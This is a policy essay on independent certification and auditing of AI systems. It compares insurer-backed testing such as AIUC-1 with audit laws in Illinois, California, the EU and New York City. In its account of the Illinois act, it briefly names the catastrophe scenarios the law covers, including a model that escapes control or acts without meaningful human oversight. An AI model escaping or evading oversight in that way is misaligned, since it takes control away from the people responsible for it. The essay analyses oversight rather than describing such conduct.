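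The objection is strong against a rule that makes certifiers pay whenever something goes wrong, but much weaker against one that makes them pay only when they were careless. Under the second rule, a certifier that made surprise visits, tested products and stated what it hadn't examined should have a good defence, even after a disaster. Even a severe shortage of certifiers wouldn't justify protecting one that knowingly signed a false certificate.

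It is hard to judge whether an AI certifier was negligent because nobody has settled what careful work looks like. A court in 2030 might have to decide whether a test from 2026 was reasonable, after later models had made it look inadequate. Written minimum checks would help both certifiers and the people suing them, as the EU's rule on surprise visits does for medical devices. Damages also can't deter a certifier beyond the point where it goes bankrupt. A certifier with $50 million in assets has the same amount to lose from a $100 million accident as from a $10 billion one.

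### Insurers who pay for the fires

Underwriters Laboratories grew out of a more direct incentive. In the 1890s, electric wiring was spreading through American buildings and sometimes set them on fire, and fire insurers paid for the damage. The insurers sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the electrical installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The next year, he used insurers' money to open a laboratory for testing electrical equipment.

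An insurer in that position has good reason to want accurate tests, because it pays for the fire if the laboratory passes a bad switch and gains nothing if the laboratory rejects a good one. The arrangement suited electrical fires particularly well. They were common, people noticed them at once, and investigators could often trace them to a product, so a few years of claims would reveal a bad test.

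Underwriters Laboratories' incentive to be careful weakened as it came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests, the usual auditee-pays arrangement. It has a long-standing reputation to protect, but that is a different motive from having to pay for fire losses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, is closer to the original model. It buys cars, crashes them and publishes graded results for each one, so buyers learn more than whether a car passed.

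### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to repeat this history with AI agents, which act without constant human supervision. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. One of AIUC's founders had been chief operating officer of METR. The company offers a standard called AIUC-1, audits against it, and insurance that pays out if an agent causes harm. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. Similarly, a developer whose agent does well in the audit could get better insurance terms.

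AIUC-1 is much closer to a product certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 is. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take dangerous actions. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the standard has more than 50 controls and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The first approved auditor was Schellman, whose affiliate certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001.

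Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. Zeltser notes that auditors competing to be "fast and easy" have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used report on how companies protect their customers' data. Documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls on safety and society.

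The most serious concern is that AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Independent accreditation bodies oversee the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but no equivalent body oversees AIUC. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

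AIUC's founders answer that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. If so, combining these jobs could be an advantage, because the company that runs the tests would pay for its own mistakes. The fire insurers of the 1890s were in much the same position.

The answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, Kvist says leading insurers trust the certificates enough to offer cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. Suppose a lenient certificate earns AIUC $50,000 and adds a 2% chance of a $10 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, leniency costs it $200,000 on average, so it should refuse to issue the certificate. If AIUC pays 5% and other insurers pay the rest, leniency costs it only $10,000, less than it earns. The other insurers would then have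 a reason to check AIUC's tests, and are better placed to do so than a hospital. They may also just raise the price or cancel the policy.

Companies such as ElevenLabs buy the cover and insurers sell it, which is evidence of demand but not yet evidence that certified agents do less harm. To show that, insurers would need to compare claims from certified and uncertified agents that do similar work for similar customers. Even then, fewer claims might only reflect that certified vendors were more careful from the start. Insurers collect this kind of information as part of their business, so AIUC-1 has a better chance than most certificates of producing good evidence, provided somebody publishes it.

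In its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that an assessment's conclusion name the exact system assessed, the tests, their limitations, the remaining risks and the changes that would require a new assessment. Buyers could fairly ask for all of this with an AIUC-1 certificate. Zeltser advises them to request the latest quarterly results too, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

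Even an insurer that bears every loss its policies cover has little reason to care about other losses. With a limit of $10 million, it pays the same for a $10 million accident as for a disaster a hundred times larger. AI failures may also happen at the same time, since one faulty update can reach every customer, and insurers tend to avoid risks that could produce thousands of claims in a week. Goldman's examples of what AIUC's insurance might cover are an agent that exposes personal information and one that misquotes tax rules. A hospital would need to check whether its developer's policy also covers injuries to patients. If it doesn't, the insurer has no financial reason to check whether the summaries leave out allergies.

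## What AI certification laws require and what legal weight they give

Lawmakers can require a check that no insurer would pay for, and they can decide how much the resulting certificate counts in court. Suppose the summarising model leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient dies. The family sues the developer, and the developer presents its certificate in court. Depending on the law, the certificate could end the case, make it harder for the family to win, or be one piece of evidence among many.

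Illinois, California, the European Union and New York City all have laws on outside checks of AI, but they differ on almost every point:

| | Illinois | California | European Union | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an outside check | The largest AI developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody, under the two new laws | Makers of some biometric systems, and of AI in products that already need one | Employers using certain automated hiring tools |
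| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | Usually the developer | Usually the system's maker | The employer or the tool's vendor |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | None | Documents and data, and the model itself if other means fail | None |
| What the public sees | A redacted report and a summary | The auditors' methods | Basic details of most listed systems | A summary of the results |
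| Who can remove an auditor | Nobody | A state agency | The national authority that approved it | Nobody |
| What a pass is worth in court | No immunity | Relevant but not conclusive | Helps against regulators, but is no complete defence to injury claims | No immunity |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The audits apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

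From 2028, each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. Every year it must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, and send it to state officials.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the first chamber, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It requires the developer to give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits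 protect secrets, but they could leave a later investigator with few working papers to examine. Nobody licenses the auditors, so the state can't revoke an auditor's license for poor work.

The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that can help with three or more of the ten steps in making a biological weapon, and another sets its limit at eight. Releasing a model that can help with five would break the first developer's framework but not the second's. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, although in Illinois anyone will be able to read and compare the two frameworks.

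The Act also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out something like a cyberattack or an assault without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Act wouldn't cover a summariser that left out allergies at a thousand hospitals, however many patients it harmed. A purchasing manager would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of such omissions from reading that the summariser's developer had passed the Illinois audit.

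A developer doesn't need to pass an audit before releasing a model. It could release one in February and receive the auditor's report in December. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an official bill analysis, quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a stricter system modelled on aviation, where models that failed to meet high safety standards could not be released or would have to be withdrawn. Anthropic also proposed that the evaluator publish its own review and judge whether the company's redactions were appropriate. In Illinois, the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions, though it has to describe and justify them.

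A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost, so bad publicity may well deter developers more than the penalty does.

The first chamber's version also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could violate this ban by advertising its audit as proof that its models can't cause a catastrophe. The version gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so a good audit report doesn't protect the developer from a claim.

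### California's voluntary scheme

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

The first law, SB 813, lets an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks apply to become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, along with procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Reasons for removal could include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but its summary still describes a commission that legislators had dropped from the bill.

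An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying more for a favorable assessment, though an IVO still has to keep its clients happy, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

The law gives IVOs no right of access, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and on changes in funding that affect their independence. They don't have to report how many systems they assessed or how many fell short, and a buyer would need those figures to tell a strict IVO from a lax one.

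The summer version of the bill was stricter than the final law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a new state commission would have written an "advanced safety standard", and an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. Under the final law, an IVO needs expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. It could meet that definition by describing a model's risks without judging whether they are acceptable.

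Supporters included the Alliance for Secure AI, which argued that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and all other fields. Legislators answered much of that objection by replacing the commission with an agency that must consult working groups. But those groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for its own auditors.

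TechNet, a trade association, complained that developers would face different and possibly incompatible rules in each state. This worry is reasonable for compulsory audits but weaker for a voluntary scheme, particularly since the law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. This disclaimer is accurate, but a hospital is more likely to see a developer's announcement that a state-designated organisation has assessed its model than to visit the agency's website.

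### From legal shield to ordinary evidence

In 2025 SB 813 offered developers a much bigger reward. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which the state attorney general would approve private certifiers. A certificate would give the developer an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. This defence can defeat a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. The family in the penicillin case could have proved that the developer carelessly ignored the fault and still have lost.

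The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one applicant and could not have changed an applicant's plan for certifying developers.

According to the committee, the defence would have protected companies that used a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have had no claim against the company or the developer. The committee also pointed out that companies using certified systems would have had a reason not to look for dangers, in case what they found made later harm look intentional.

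Immunity would also have given buyers a new reason to drop their own checks. Even a hospital that knew the certificate was weak could sensibly have dropped them, because it would have had immunity even if the certificate did not protect patients.

The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which would have protected only the developer. The court would start by assuming that a certified developer had been careful, and the family would have to produce evidence that it hadn't. That is fairer than immunity, but most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

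Suppose an allergy fault would cost the developer $2 million a year in successful claims, and fixing it would cost $500,000:

- Under ordinary liability, fixing the fault saves the developer $1.5 million.
- With an affirmative defence, the claims fail and the developer has no financial reason to fix anything, apart from its reputation.
- With a rebuttable presumption, the result depends on how many good claims fail for lack of evidence. If half of them fail, the fault still costs $1 million and the repair is worthwhile. If 80% fail, the fault costs $400,000 and leaving it alone is cheaper.

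Supporters of the 2025 bill, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that developers needed legal clarity. A voluntary scheme also needs to offer some reward, or few developers will apply. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a good standard. They saw no reason why injured people should lose their rights because of a bad one.

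The opponents largely won. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit performed to a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

The wording refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, so it can work against the developer. If an IVO had warned the developer about missing allergies and the developer had done nothing, the family's lawyer would want the jury to see the report. A developer worried about this might not order a voluntary audit.

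### A register of AI auditors

The second California law, AB 1405, concerns audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out such an audit must first join a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the full text.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists any accreditations, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't provide for an exam or for testing those methods. Yet the auditor must show its registration number in all its advertisements for these audits, where readers may mistake it for a mark of approval. The statement that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website.

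AB 1405 has better rules for audit reports. Each report must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. An auditor who never tested long records would have to say so if long records were within the scope. A rule like this could have helped anyone relying on the Rana Plaza audits. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

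Registered auditors can't check their own work or, apart from a reasonable fee, have any financial interest in the client that would be likely to affect their judgement. They can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the client in the past year. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans seeking or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

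Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove an offender after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its requirements on independence and expertise, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of auditing and professional discipline, but the board will judge work on a technology that most accountants have never tested.

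The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the arguments over an earlier version of the bill. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, said audits might have caught automated systems with error rates above 90% before they affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed mandatory audits, arguing that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources.

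That objection was largely accurate, but it can become a reason never to begin. Firms have little reason to train AI auditors while no law requires audits, and legislators are reluctant to require audits while there are so few auditors. By July 2026, legislators had removed compulsory audits from at least four other California bills, including the one that became the state's main law on frontier AI. The register addresses part of the problem by setting rules of conduct before there is demand for audits.

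### Self-assessment and outside checks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws in one respect. A company can't legally sell a high-risk system until the system has been assessed, though the company often does the assessment itself.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The company follows the usual procedure for that product, and the notified body that checks the product also considers the AI requirements.

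The other group is a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. For all of these except biometrics, such as facial recognition, the company checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. For biometrics, the company may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.

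A buyer could easily miss the difference between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, since both lead to a CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number on a hiring tool means that the company selling it judged for itself that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

When a notified body is involved, the company normally chooses and pays it, as PIP did with its breast implants. The notified body has stronger rights to information than an IVO in California. It can examine the training and testing data, and can ask for access to the model itself if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. Its certificates for the listed uses last up to four years, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The national authority that approved a notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

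If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that its system meets the EU AI Act requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This rule is called the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request and whose reference the EU has published. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption, because ISO did not write that standard for the Act.

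Under a presumption like this, regulators start by assuming that a product that meets the standard complies with the law, even if the standard has a gap. If a standard for summarising software had a weak test for omissions, for example, every product that passed the test would be presumed compliant. The Act partly remedies this by letting authorities order a company to deal with a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous, though they would first have to discover the danger.

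The presumption gives a company limited protection when an injured patient sues. Under new EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can take compliance with safety requirements into account, but compliance alone doesn't defeat a claim. If the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective.

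Whether the record summariser needs an outside check depends heavily on what its developer says it is for. Under the EU's medical-device rules, a notified body generally has to assess software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A developer that sells the same model as a tool for reducing paperwork may be able to avoid those rules, even if doctors read the summaries before prescribing.

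The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

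The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, women have an impact ratio of 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing it. Job applicants can still sue for discrimination, and the published figure may help them.

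In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators tested compliance by searching the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study couldn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and one other factor 30% each, needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets the test, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decide.

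The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers had tools that the law covered, but 9% if 200 did, and outsiders couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. An employer that received an embarrassing audit could also give the tool less weight and stop publishing, so the published results may look better than the full set would.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them.

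The comptroller's staff also did something close to a back-check by reviewing the same 32 companies the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors could not confirm these cases because they faced the same difficulty as the students.

Better enforcement would help, but the department would still need to know which employers use these tools. A simple remedy would be to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one, so that a missing document would be a clear violation.

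### The federal draft and other states

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would require the largest developers to use IVOs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license and oversee the IVOs.

According to the California Assembly committee's summary of the draft, a developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials, records and access to staff. The center would receive the results, could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence, and could refer cases to the US attorney general. It would publish only combined findings, so a buyer couldn't learn from its reports how any one developer had done. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*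 (2026) adds that developers could face fines and injunctions.

The draft improves on the Illinois law by having the IVO assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. A developer might then fail the assessment for setting its danger threshold at eight steps out of ten, even if it kept to that threshold.

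Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This could replace the Illinois audits with federal ones, which might be an improvement. But if the federal scheme started late or Congress weakened it, audits might not be compulsory for a period.

Other states have been considering similar ideas. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia decided to study the subject first, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

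The federal draft has not become law. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (ArentFox Schiff, 2026) reported in June that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee because parts of the industry and members of Congress opposed it. Axios described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In September, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) quoted SB 813's author as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom called for national rules at the signing.
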